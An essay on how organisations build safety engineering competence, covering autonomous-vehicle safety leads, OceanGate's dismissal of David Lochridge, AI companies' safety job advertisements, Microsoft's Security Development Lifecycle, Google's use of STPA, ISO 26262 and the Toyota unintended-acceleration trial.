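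Hersman's time at Waymo left better evidence. In October 2020 the company described how it decides that a vehicle is ready for the road, and published data on 47 collisions over 6.1 million miles (9.8 million km) of automated driving in Arizona. Of these, 18 had happened on the road and 29 came from simulations of what would have followed if the human driver had not taken over. Waymo was counting near misses as evidence of danger, which NASA had failed to do with the foam that struck Atlantis. But the publications may have owed more to Waymo's existing safety team than to Hersman, because the company had employed safety engineers long before she arrived, and her successor, Mauricio Peña, already worked there.

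Beuse joined Uber when it was rebuilding after Tempe and headed its new safety department. In 2019 Uber published the structure of the safety case it intended to complete for its cars. When Uber sold its self-driving unit, he went to lead safety at Aurora, which published a safety case framework in 2021. In 2024 Aurora postponed its first driverless truck service from the end of that year to the following spring because it had not finished validating the system. The public record does not establish who made that decision, but a delay for that reason is stronger evidence that a company applies safety engineering in practice than a published framework is.

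Kenner had the least time. Cruise appointed him four months after its 2023 crash in San Francisco. He reported to the president, Craig Glidden, and oversaw the safety management system. Cruise resumed testing with safety drivers in several cities, but in December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business. Kenner left two months later in layoffs that removed about half the staff. Uber's head of operational safety had expected this work to take much longer than the year Kenner had.

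None of this shows whether any of the four could have stopped a launch against the chief executive's wishes. A title such as chief safety officer doesn't prove that they could, and neither does a short reporting line to the chief executive, who may be the one who wants to launch. Kenner's career shows how ideas of proper practice spread, as DiMaggio and Powell described. He had worked at Uber and Aurora before Cruise, so three of the main American developers drew on his experience within a few years.

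### OceanGate and the dismissal of David Lochridge

OceanGate, a company in Washington state that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, dismissed a specialist who had recognised the danger of its submersible, Titan. On 18 June 2023, Titan imploded and killed all five people on board, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush, who was piloting. Most deep-diving submersibles that carry people have metal hulls, but Titan's was largely carbon fibre. According to AP's *Titan sub disaster was caused by weak safety and oversight* (2025), US Coast Guard investigators concluded in a report published in August 2025 that the accident was preventable and that flaws from the hull's design and construction had weakened it.

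In January 2018, David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, gave the company a written inspection report that listed defects and objected to plans to carry people without better hull testing. OceanGate fired him within days and later sued him. The Jerusalem Post reported that he told the Coast Guard's hearing he was fired after raising concerns. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) quoted his testimony that it was "inevitable something was going to happen".

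In 2019, OceanGate found a crack in the hull that Lochridge had inspected, which partly confirmed his warning while there was still time to act on it. The company built a replacement, also from carbon fibre, which began diving to the Titanic in 2021 and later failed. By the time the crack was found, OceanGate no longer employed Lochridge, who was best placed to ask whether a second hull would be any better, and it did not have the vessel independently reviewed.

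His dismissal also affected the people who stayed. According to AP, the Coast Guard found that OceanGate used the firing of senior staff, and the threat of it, to discourage employees and contractors from raising safety concerns. It also found "glaring disparities" between the company's written safety protocols and its actual practice. A firm in this position can be worse off than one that never hired a specialist, because everyone there has seen that people who object can be fired.

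Rush also controlled Titan's warning system, whose sensors were meant to detect when the hull was beginning to fail. According to the Jerusalem Post's account of the Coast Guard report, he set all the alert thresholds himself, and the system had no audible alarm because he opposed one. Rush was OceanGate's chief executive and Titan's pilot, and he also judged what risk was acceptable. Uber had made a similar but milder mistake by giving the safety manager's duties to its head of operations.

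Lochridge also took his complaint to the federal workplace safety agency, and the Coast Guard later criticised its slow handling of the case as a missed opportunity. He had the expertise and a senior title, and he put his objections in writing, but he had no protection from the person he was contradicting and no outside body acted in time.

### What AI companies advertise for

Frontier AI developers rarely publish who holds which powers over safety, but they do publish job advertisements. These list required and preferred experience, so they are a rough guide to the competence a company thinks it lacks.

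In July 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, advertised for someone to write safety cases showing that its safeguards were adequate for models with dangerous capabilities. The advertisement, *Safety Case Specialist (Safety Mitigations)*, survives as a copy on a recruitment site. Anthropic hoped to learn from systems safety, aerospace, autonomous vehicles, nuclear security and other fields, and planned an interdisciplinary team to adapt the best practices from each. But it listed experience in systems safety or in writing safety cases among the things that strong candidates "may also have". In the main list, it asked for general abilities, such as breaking down complex problems and mastering new technical fields quickly.

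Anthropic's *Safety Cases Manager, Responsible Scaling Team, London* advertised a related post managing the safeguards themselves, from requirements to validation. The listing contained the same passage about learning from other industries, but Anthropic asked for project management and technical leadership and did not mention systems safety experience.

OpenAI's clearest request for traditional safety engineering was a 2026 job posting, *Lead Safety Engineer, Robotics*. The person hired will lead hazard analyses and FMEAs, write safety cases and turn safety requirements into design decisions from the earliest stages. A functional safety engineer from a car company would recognise nearly every duty in the posting. It also names IEC 61508 and several standards for machines and industrial robots.

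OpenAI also has a team called Safety Engineering, but it uses the term differently. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* is a posting for a web developer to build internal tools that researchers and policy writers use to label data and review failures. The tools may well help make the models safer, but the job requires no knowledge of hazard analysis, and a count of safety engineers by job title would still include it.

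| Post | Experience of safety engineering | Annual base pay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Safety Case Specialist | Optional | $320,000–405,000 |
| Anthropic, Safety Cases Manager | Not mentioned | £265,000–400,000 |
| OpenAI, Lead Safety Engineer, Robotics | Preferred, with standards named | $381,000–423,000 |
| OpenAI, Software Engineer, Safety Engineering | Not mentioned | $185,000–385,000 |

The robotics post may differ from the others because there are standards for robots. A company that sells a robot may need to certify it, and its customers' insurers will ask questions that a functional safety engineer knows how to answer. No comparable standards existed for language models when Anthropic wrote its advertisements, and few people anywhere had written a safety case for one. Requiring safety engineering experience might have left the company with hardly any candidates who also understood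 AI. But it could have required that experience for one post and knowledge of AI for another, and the interdisciplinary team it described would have needed both kinds of people.

The most senior advertised post was OpenAI's Head of Preparedness, who leads the company's work on severe risks from its models. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* that the job paid $555,000 a year plus equity, about a third more than the top of the range for the robotics lead. Sam Altman, the chief executive, linked the job to cybersecurity, biological risks and systems that can improve themselves. Aleksander Madry, who previously held the post, moved to a role in AI reasoning in 2024.

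The company filled the post with Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Someone from a close competitor already understands the technology and can start work at once. But if Song and colleagues' second condition applies here, such a recruit will bring less new knowledge than someone from aviation or nuclear power. AI companies can spread good practice by hiring from each other, but they can't acquire methods this way that none of them has.

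In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also looked for people who understand particular weapons. Digital Watch's *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists* describes an Anthropic post for a policy specialist on chemical weapons and explosives. The specialist would design and monitor limits on what Anthropic's models say about these weapons, and would respond to urgent cases. OpenAI was hiring researchers and a threat modeller to identify and forecast the risks of frontier systems.

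Subject specialists such as chemists fill a gap, because a software engineer may not recognise which answer would help someone build a bomb. They can identify dangerous information, but a safety engineer examines how it could get out despite the safeguards, whether one fault could disable two safeguards at once, and who would notice. A company that hires only subject specialists may therefore know its hazards well but misjudge its protection against them.

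### Powers and numbers

Job advertisements describe the person a company hoped to find when it wrote them. The person it hired may have had far more experience than the advertisement required, or the company may have hired nobody. Firms also fill senior posts through personal contacts, without advertising. Anthropic encouraged people to apply even if they did not meet every qualification, so the qualifications it listed were not strict requirements. Because outsiders also read them, advertisements are partly formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan warned can differ from what an organization actually does.

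It is even harder to judge from job posts how much power safety specialists have. OpenAI's robotics post describes a suitable candidate as someone who enjoys "influencing engineering decisions without direct authority", and Anthropic's London post lists skill in influencing without authority. Technology companies use such phrases for many jobs that cut across teams, so they do not prove that safety staff have little power. But an engineer who can only persuade depends on the goodwill of the people whose schedule is at stake. Anthropic's 2024 post is more promising on this point, because the safety case specialist was to present findings to the board and other decision-makers. This would give the board a source of information besides the managers who want to release a model.

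Olson (2026) argued in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports Olson's estimate of roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI, and two or three were at xAI.

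The estimate uses no firm definition of safety work, and its total does not distinguish a web developer on a safety team from someone who has led a hazard analysis. The number of people who could do the job in OpenAI's robotics advertisement may be much smaller than 373. A total also does not show where the gaps are. Before the Tempe crash, a count of Uber's safety staff would have included its System Safety team but would not have shown that the company had no such team for operations.

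People who have held these jobs can say more about what happens inside the companies, although those who speak publicly have often left unhappy. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the autumn of 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company "has thrived by trial and error". *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he argued in an essay for *The Atlantic* that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. He later called OpenAI's culture "broken" in an interview for *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026).

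This is one person's account, and he worked on transparency rather than hazard analysis. But his complaint is about how the whole company works, which a few more specialists could not change alone. In a nuclear plant, operators, maintenance crews and managers all have safety duties, and the specialists depend on them to report what they see.

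## Training the engineers already there

If a firm has ten safety specialists and 1,000 engineers, each specialist covers 100 engineers. If the number of engineers then doubles twice and the firm hires no more specialists, each covers 400. Assuming 1,800 working hours a year, a specialist who did nothing else could spend four and a half hours a year with each engineer, down from 18. Fast-growing firms reach this point quickly. Uber's self-driving unit doubled in size more than four times in about three years.

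Keeping the original ratio would take 30 more specialists, so in practice ordinary engineers have to do most of the safety work. Microsoft tried this approach for software security, which protects programs against deliberate attack. Google has more recently tried it with a method taken directly from safety engineering.

### Microsoft stops work on Windows

In 2000 and 2001 the ILOVEYOU, Code Red and Nimda worms spread rapidly through computers running Microsoft's software. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates sent all employees a memo that put security ahead of new features, and Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* gives these attacks as the reason. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, wrote that the memo began the company's third security initiative in a year and was more likely to succeed than the earlier two, partly because it came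 from the top of the company.

Microsoft already had security specialists. *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (Howard, 2000) described a central team that advised product groups and taught developers, few of whom had formal training in building secure products. The team had therefore been at work for at least two years when the memo appeared, and the worms had spread anyway. In 2002 the team gained the right to call on everyone else's time.

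In the last week of January, about four members of the team trained all 8,500 people who contributed to Windows. In CODE Magazine's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, Lipner, one of the leaders of the effort, recalled that they filled a room for about 950 people ten times, with separate courses for developers, testers and program managers. Each trainer taught more than 2,000 people on average, far more than hiring could have covered.

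From 1 February the whole Windows division stopped its normal work and looked for security flaws. Lipner said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that the shutdown lasted through March and was chaotic, with the security team only "one step ahead of the developers" and some of its methods "pretty awful". A named person had to check the code in each Windows file and sign it off as secure. If someone later found a flaw, Microsoft could ask that person how it had got through, as Lipner explained in Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Exec* (2002).

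If all 8,500 people spent the full two months on security, the halt took about 1,400 person-years, or $140 million in labour at an assumed $100,000 per person-year. Microsoft also postponed its new family of server products and a test version of its SQL Server database while the review continued, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Puts Meat Behind Security Push*.

### From a two-month push to a routine

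A halt on that scale is hard to repeat for every product. In 2004 Microsoft's senior leaders approved a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which spread the same work over a product's entire development. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the process, which Microsoft was making mandatory for any software that handled personal data, connected to a network or was likely to be used in an organisation. Stand-alone games for young children were exempt. Howard told eWeek that by March 2005 the SDL covered about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped.

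The process starts with threat modelling, the security counterpart to hazard analysis. For each component, the team lists what needs protecting and every interface through which someone could reach it. They then work out what an attacker could do, how likely that is and what would prevent it. For a program that opens pictures sent by email, for example, a team might conclude that an attacker could hide instructions in a malformed picture file and take over the computer.

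Because of that conclusion, developers later take special care with the code that reads picture files. A scanning tool searches the code for common mistakes, such as writing more data into a block of memory than it can hold. Another tool feeds the program many malformed pictures to see whether any make it fail, a technique called fuzzing. Trained developers also read the code, because the scanners miss some errors.

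Microsoft's security team considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the process. Bug counts understate its value because it prevents some bugs from being written. The team also recognised that a threat model achieves nothing unless someone acts on it.

Software covered by the SDL could not ship until the central security team had carried out a Final Security Review. The reviewers went back over bugs that the product team had dismissed as irrelevant to security, and checked whether recent attacks on similar software would work on this one. For major products, they also tried to break in. The review gave top management an overall picture of how well the product would withstand attack, as well as a pass or fail. The first review, of Windows Server 2003, significantly changed which features were on by default.

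Lipner and Howard did not regard the attempted break-ins as a good way to find bugs. If the testers found many, the earlier work had been poor, and the team needed to redo it and perhaps improve the training or the tools. Fixing only the bugs the testers found would leave the cause in place.

Microsoft deliberately kept the central team small relative to its engineering workforce. The team assigned each product team an adviser, called a "security buddy" internally, from the first planning meeting until release. Advisers helped teams solve their problems themselves. Engineers on products covered by the SDL had to take a security course every year, and new developers had to complete their training within 30 days of joining. The 30-day rule matters most for a fast-growing firm, because it makes training keep pace with hiring.

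### What the vulnerability counts can prove

Lipner and Howard compared the security bulletins Microsoft issued in the year after releasing Windows 2000, which predated the process, with those from the year after Windows Server 2003, which went through most of it. They also compared the bulletins for SQL Server in the 24 months before and after an update that followed a security push, and did the same for the email server Exchange over 18 months. They reported significant improvements in all three products. Code Red had spread through an earlier version of Microsoft's web server. The version in Windows Server 2003 had needed only one bulletin in two years, for a component not installed by default.

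These comparisons suggest that the work helped, but they do not measure how much. A bulletin announces a flaw that somebody found, so the count depends on how hard people looked as well as on how many flaws there were, and attackers and researchers may have taken less interest in some products than in others. The counts for SQL Server and Exchange could also have fallen because people had already found the easiest flaws. Microsoft had no severity ratings when it released Windows 2000 and assigned them afterwards. It also changed its training, tools, reviews and default settings at about the same time, so the totals cannot show which of these changes mattered. Lipner and Howard themselves called it premature to draw firm conclusions. *Results, Not Resolutions* (Schneier on Security, 2002), published a week after Gates's memo, had warned that progress in trustworthiness is harder to measure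 than progress in performance or features.

Another of Microsoft's checks is more convincing. When outsiders reported a flaw in an existing product, the company tested whether the same attack would work on the version still in development. In a growing number of cases, changes the developers had already made or planned would have blocked it. Because the attack is the same, the comparison does not depend on how much attention each version received. But Microsoft ran the tests and reported the results itself.

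### How the practice spread to other firms

Microsoft made its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) easy to copy. It published books based on its internal practice, sold courses and in 2008 released a description of the SDL for outsiders, as Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) recounts. Firms that wanted to adopt the SDL could read how an experienced company did the work. Learning from carmakers in this way is much harder because their hazard analyses are confidential.

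The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) is a recurring study of the security activities firms carry out. Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026) covers 111 organisations. Digital IT News' *Black Duck Releases BSIMM16 on AI and Compliance Shifts in AppSec* reports that they employed 223,700 developers working on about 91,200 applications.

In the mid-2010s, participating firms had on average about one software security specialist for every 75 developers. That figure averages the firms' ratios, so it can hide thin coverage at large firms. If one firm has two specialists for 100 developers and another has 50 for 10,000, the average of their ratios is one in 80, but the two firms together have one specialist for every 194 developers. Even at one in 75, the developers in the 2026 study would have about 3,000 specialists, each responsible for some 30 applications, which is too many for one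 person to examine closely while they are all changing.

Many firms therefore rely on volunteers, usually called security champions. These are developers, testers or architects with an interest in security who stay in their product teams and act as a link to the specialists. According to Synopsys, which used to run the study, some firms choose one or two in each product group, while others choose them by technology or region. A champion knows the product and is present when the team makes small design decisions that no specialist would hear about. But champions have the same manager and deadlines as the rest of the team, so they cannot replace independent checking.

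Synopsys has said that champions' programmes have a measurable impact, but BSIMM is poorly suited to proving this. Firms choose to take part, and those that do probably take security more seriously than most. A firm with champions is also likely to have a larger budget and more support from its managers, either of which could explain better results. The study mainly records what firms do, rather than whether their software then has fewer flaws. Synopsys and Black Duck have also sold security products and services, so they benefit when firms decide to do more about security. BSIMM is stronger evidence that these practices have become common among firms that care about security than that the practices work.

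### Google borrows a method from safety engineering

For years, the site reliability engineers who keep Google's services running worked with error budgets, which allow a service a certain amount of failure. Developers can release changes freely until they have used it up. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) explain that error budgets do not suit losses that must never happen, such as a privacy breach. They also wanted to find failures that had never occurred before, which studying past outages does not reliably reveal.

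They turned to system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that uses a model of who or what controls a system to find unsafe commands and decisions. It came from MIT, and engineers in the aerospace, nuclear and medical fields were already using it. A 2021 outage at Google involved the kind of problem STPA is meant to find. Google had a program that lowered the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. The program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a new quota far below what the service needed. It waited several weeks before applying the cut so that someone could intervene, but nobody had arranged for it to notify anyone. The cut took effect and caused a significant outage.

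The program had done what its designers intended with the information it received. Google's engineers had worked much harder on the calculation than on where its figures came from, and they have since found the same imbalance in many other systems. Uber's one-second braking delay had a similar flaw, because it gave the operator no alert.

Google first used STPA in 2020 and held its first class, for 40 people, in 2021. Its engineers learned from John Thomas of MIT, and *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) still drew on his 2021 class materials. One student quoted in *Evaluation comments from professionals*, a page that promotes Thomas's teaching, had already tried the method on Google's systems in 2021 but needed the class to understand the thinking behind it. The slides in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) show that Google employees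 were teaching alongside Thomas by March 2026.

The most detailed trial concerned a planned system for marking closed roads on Google Maps. Theo Klein, an engineer on Maps who says he used to be "an STPA hater", described it in Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. The system would compare each new list of closures with the previous one and add any new ones. Everyone who had looked at the design approved it. Klein asked the developers for an hour and a half of their time, in which they found three flaws.

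One flaw was that the system relied on the previous list matching the map. If it tried to add a closure and failed, the closure would still be on that list the next time, so the system would detect no change and never retry. Drivers could then be sent into a street closed for a parade. The developers asked for more sessions, and five engineers found seven flaws. Finding and fixing them took about 27 hours of work in total. The fixes meant rewriting a document, because nobody had built the system yet. Klein and colleagues estimate that fixing the flaws after launch would have taken months.

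Falzone and Treynor Sloss report hundreds of potential failure scenarios from analyses that each took weeks of engineer time. These results are promising, but they come from people who promote the method inside Google, and identifying a scenario does not necessarily prevent an outage. The results also do not show what five engineers would have found in 27 hours of ordinary design review. The road closure case is persuasive mainly because reviewers had already approved the design.

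Google also changed the method. Klein said that his colleagues usually complete about 20% of an analysis, because by then they have found so much to fix. Jeffrey Snover, a senior Google engineer, contrasted this with MIT's approach, which was meant for nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, where engineers have to deal with every problem. Stopping early makes sense for a map, since the team can correct what it missed, but it is riskier for a system that could kill people, because the fatal flaw might be in the 80% left unanalyzed.

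### From the classroom to the job

Training more engineers proved harder than finding flaws. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus is unusually open about what went wrong.

| Format | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Classes using examples from other industries, such as a lost Mars probe | Engineers found them interesting but did not see how they applied to software |
| Two-day workshop on modelling control | Seven participants brought seven different systems, more than the instructors could master |
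| Three-day workshop on the whole method | Places filled within days, but only about half of those registered came, and most of those who did never analysed their own systems |
| Tutorials of 30 and 60 minutes | Meant to reach more people and direct the keenest to the workshop |
| Recorded lessons with templates and homework | Meant to get engineers started on their own systems as they learn |

Most participants in the three-day workshop did not use what they had learned, even though they had chosen to come and said they enjoyed it. The number of people a firm has trained can therefore overstate how many use the training. Holthaus's remedy was to make the exercise part of the job, so that engineers who finish the course have already begun a real analysis, which an expert can then help them complete.

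Microsoft's engineers went straight from the classroom to checking their own code, in time their managers had set aside for it. Later, the company's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) required security work on every project, and a team that skipped it would have to explain why at the final review before release. Tools also helped, because a scanner checks code even when its author has forgotten the training. According to Black Duck, the more advanced firms in BSIMM are shifting from periodic classes to guidance built into the tools developers use every day.

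Google has relied more on local advocates. Holthaus hopes that early adopters will promote STPA in their own teams, and Klein's conversion suggests that this can work. One instructor in *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) had applied STPA and a related method to dozens of Google's systems over five years. Although that is a lot of work for one person, it covers very little of a company of Google's size. Where the consequences of failure are high, Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, recommend requiring certified practitioners, a plan for the analysis and a formal sign-off by the engineer who leads it.

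### Why safety is harder to teach than security

Attackers and independent researchers kept finding flaws in Microsoft's software. The company investigated their reports and sometimes updated its scanning tools or ordered a review of a whole subsystem. A developer could learn within months that a piece of code was unsafe, and a manager who doubted the value of the training could read about the latest attack in the newspaper.

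Safety engineers rarely learn of their mistakes so quickly. Nobody is searching for the combination of events in which a car fails to recognise a pedestrian, so a poor hazard analysis can go unnoticed until that combination occurs, and someone may die when it does.

Security flaws also recur in similar forms across very different programs, so one scanner can find memory errors in both a database and a picture viewer. Hazards depend more on what a product does and where people use it. No general-purpose tool would have found that Uber's software didn't account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, because finding this required knowing the streets as well as the code. Safety training therefore has to develop more judgement than security training does, with less help from tools.

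AI developers have problems of both kinds. Users constantly try to get around a model's safeguards, so a developer soon learns which ones are weak. A rare and serious failure during a model's ordinary work may come with much less warning. Experience with users' attempts to get around safeguards could make a firm overconfident about these rare failures.

A firm can create some of the missing feedback by asking independent engineers to look for hazards in a finished design and comparing their list with the team's own. If they find many that the team missed, Lipner and Howard's advice about break-in tests applies. The team should fix those hazards, but also repeat its analysis and find out why it fell short.

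## Technical standards

An independent check of this kind happens only if someone in the firm insists on it. A technical standard can make such checks routine across an industry, because customers, auditors and courts can all hold a firm to the same list of steps. Carmakers, for example, quickly adopted the functional safety standard ISO 26262 after it appeared in 2011, although no government demanded it, according to Automotive IQ's *Car safety*. Contracts and the fear of lawsuits did much to spread it.

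### Car electronics before the standard

Carmakers were already doing much of what the standard would later require. *Safety Assurance Processes for Automotive Electronics*, a chapter of a 2012 US National Academies study, drew on visits to four large carmakers and a major supplier. It found that carmakers set safety requirements early, used methods such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), tested their systems and planned for failures. In an electronic throttle, for example, two sensors measured how far the driver had pressed the accelerator, and a second processor monitored the first. If the sensors disagreed, the computer recorded a fault and might limit the engine's power, leaving only enough to drive slowly to a garage.

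Each firm chose its own methods and kept them confidential, so the committee could not determine how diligently any of them worked or how widely they used good software engineering practices. Suppliers wrote most of the software and hid their designs even from the carmakers. US rules required brakes to meet a minimum performance but did not prescribe how to design or analyse them. European regulators also required evidence that a carmaker had carried out safety analyses.

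*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a 2008 study in which Törner and Öhman interviewed ten engineers at three Swedish automotive companies. The engineers worried that suppliers would withhold the technical details a safety case needs. A carmaker could not solve this alone, because its suppliers also sold to its competitors and would not want a different procedure for each customer.

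### From IEC 61508 to ISO 26262

IEC 61508, the general standard from 1998, did not suit cars well. *Safe proceed* notes that a car could contain up to 100 microprocessors, with software controlling 85% of its functions, and that carmakers needed a standard they could pass down through their supply chains. The general standard also concentrates on adding a safety function to equipment, such as the brake on the spinning blade. In *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard*, Van Eikema Hommes (2012) considered the car standard's framework for removing hazards from the design a strength.

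A German industry group began work on ISO 26262 in the early 2000s, and international drafting started in 2005. The drafters wanted a lean standard but ended up with ten parts and about 1,000 requirements. A public draft appeared in 2009, so firms did not have to wait for the final text. Ismail and Liu (2014), in *ISO 26262 automotive functional safety*, found that publications about the standard increased from that year, and that more came from European countries that had helped to draft it than from elsewhere. In Japan, the automobile research institute JARI took part in a working group from 2005, and one of its joint research groups later wrote a practical guide to four of the parts. Drafting thus trained the engineers who took part, so their firms had experts before competitors could buy the standard.

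*Functional Safety Research Considerations for Heavy Vehicles* (Kellom, Monfalcone and Pape, 2020) concluded that the standard codified existing practices. But a member of the drafting team told the National Academies committee that even experienced firms would find the transition hard because they would have to reorganise and produce new documents. Managers now had to review and sign off key safety decisions at every stage.

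Many firms began with a pilot project, since changing the process halfway through a car's development is difficult. General Motors applied the standard to the battery of its Volt, an electric car with a backup petrol engine. The truck maker Scania tried it in 2012 on a fuel gauge, as Kellom and colleagues recount. A faulty gauge can be dangerous because a driver who runs out of fuel without warning loses the engine and with it the power steering. Scania's engineers could reuse their existing hazard analysis and specifications, but the company had never documented a safety argument so rigorously, and the engineers found that it needed to improve how it traced one document to another.

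Pilot projects could also be misleading. Firms told Van Eikema Hommes that the early concept phase was easy, but that they struggled to fit the pilot system into a car whose other parts they had not developed to the standard.

### Contracts, liability and certificates

The standard spread from carmakers to thousands of suppliers through contracts. When a carmaker buys a brake system, the two firms sign a development interface agreement, which lists who will do each analysis, test and review. The supplier then needs similar agreements with the firms that make its chips and software. Kellom and colleagues found that suppliers serving both carmakers and truck makers applied the standard to truck parts to some extent before it covered trucks. According to Eustacchio (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, contracts increasingly set out who is responsible for hazard analysis and safety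 validation.

This is coercive pressure in DiMaggio and Powell's sense, and fear of liability adds to it. Ekkehard Helmig, a German lawyer writing for the conference organiser IQPC, explained that German courts require a manufacturer to take every reasonable safety measure that the state of the art allows when it puts a product on the market. ISO 26262 is voluntary, but because the car industry regards it as the state of the art, a firm that ignores it will have trouble showing that it took enough care. Following the standard does not guarantee a successful defence, since a court can find that science had already moved beyond it.

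The standard also created work for assessors. Confirmation reviews check individual documents, audits check whether the firm followed the required processes, and assessments evaluate whether the finished system achieves functional safety. The higher the ASIL, the more independent the checker must be. Helmig pointed out that a safety manager's authority still depends on company management and on the manager's ability to stand firm when colleagues disagree.

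Testing organisations such as Germany's TÜV companies sell courses that end in an examination and a personal certificate. Customers can ask for the certificate and engineers can show it to their next employer, which helps the standard spread.

Software tools also spread safety engineering competence. Engineers must assess whether a fault in a tool, such as the compiler that turns their code into machine instructions, could introduce or hide an error in the product, and how likely they would be to notice. If they would probably miss the error, they must qualify the tool, for example by testing it against known cases. Tool vendors therefore sell ready-made qualification evidence, and a firm that buys it acquires part of the practice. In Van Eikema Hommes's assessment, firms complained about the number of tools they would have to qualify.

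*Exclusive Survey Results*, a trade survey that Automotive IQ published ahead of a conference in March 2013, reported that nearly 90% of respondents' companies had begun to implement the standard. Of those, 20% had finished, 44% had mostly finished and 36% were starting. About 18% of all respondents' companies had therefore fully implemented the standard some 16 months after it was published.

These figures are weak evidence. The organisers sent the survey to more than 600 people but did not publish the number of replies. Their percentages fit only 28 replies, with 25 respondents having begun and five having finished. People interested in a conference on applying ISO 26262 were more likely than others to work for firms that used it, and respondents judged their own progress. The comments are more informative. One respondent wrote that customers had requested the standard but then, to save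 money, tried to avoid any rating above QM, the level that needs no special safety measures.

### Toyota's software in court

Courts can judge a firm's software against a voluntary standard even when no law requires the firm to follow it. This happened to Toyota in 2013, in a case about a car designed before ISO 26262 existed.

In August 2009, a Lexus accelerated to more than 160 km/h near San Diego and crashed, killing all four people in it. Investigators blamed a floor mat that had trapped the accelerator. Toyota recalled nearly eight million vehicles in 2009 and 2010 for trapped or sticking pedals, according to the US Department of Transportation (2011). Many owners suspected the electronic throttle instead, so NHTSA asked NASA to examine it.

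NASA's engineers did not find an electronic cause for unintended acceleration in Toyota vehicles. The transport secretary, Ray LaHood, went further and announced that there was none, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*. Investigators also examined 58 cases closely and concluded that the driver had probably pressed the wrong pedal in about two-thirds of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sudden acceleration in Toyota vehicles not an electronic issue, U.S. study finds*.

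A jury in Oklahoma heard a case about the software in October 2013. Jean Bookout, aged 76, had been driving a 2005 Camry in September 2007 when it sped through a junction and hit an embankment. She was seriously injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake. Her lawyers blamed the throttle software and pointed to 46 metres of skid marks as a sign that she had been braking while the throttle was open.

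Two software experts, Michael Barr and Philip Koopman, testified against Toyota. Koopman (2014) set out the technical argument in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*. The car's main processor switched between many small programs, called tasks. One, known in court as Task X, calculated how far to open the throttle and also ran most of the fail-safes. If a fault stopped Task X, the throttle could stay open while the fail-safes that should have caught the problem were no longer running.

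A watchdog timer, which restarts a processor when its software stops responding, should have caught the loss of Task X, but Koopman said that Toyota's did not detect it. Another check acted only when the brake pedal changed position, so a driver who was already braking might have had to take her foot completely off the brake to trigger it. The two pedal sensors also gave less protection than they seemed to, because both signals passed through the same input circuit on one chip.

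Koopman also estimated how often these defences would have to handle hardware faults. Toyota built about 430,000 Camrys a year. If each was driven for an hour a day, and its chip had 0.2 dangerous faults per million hours, the fleet would have about 31 such faults a year. To meet the target that ISO 26262 later set for ASIL D, the fail-safes would have had to catch 95% of them.

The experts judged Toyota's software against guidelines from MISRA, a British motor industry group that had published advice on vehicle software in 1994 and rules for the C programming language in 1998. Neither was mandatory. Toyota did not claim to have followed the 1994 guidelines and explained that its own coding rules were older than MISRA's. NASA had checked the code against 35 of the MISRA rules and found 7,134 violations of 14 of them, and Barr's team later counted 80,000 violations in all. According to testimony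 that Koopman cites, Toyota also had no system for tracking bugs and reviewed only some of the code, informally.

On 24 October the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" for others. It was the first jury to accept that faulty electronics could make a Toyota accelerate by itself (*Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case*, Los Angeles Times, 2013). Toyota had won three earlier trials, but none had involved the software defect that Barr described (*Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict*, Los Angeles Times, 2013). The company settled before the jury could consider punitive damages, and by the summer of 2014 it was settling hundreds of other cases.

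Engineers still disagree about the cause. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr maintained that his team had found the defects that NASA could not. Koopman added that NASA had worked to a tight schedule, had not analysed the software in the monitoring chip and had credited the 2005 car with a memory protection it lacked. A critique in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* (2016) objected that nearly all complex software has bugs and that many measures of its quality are subjective. An expert can therefore overwhelm a jury with real faults without connecting any of them to the crash.

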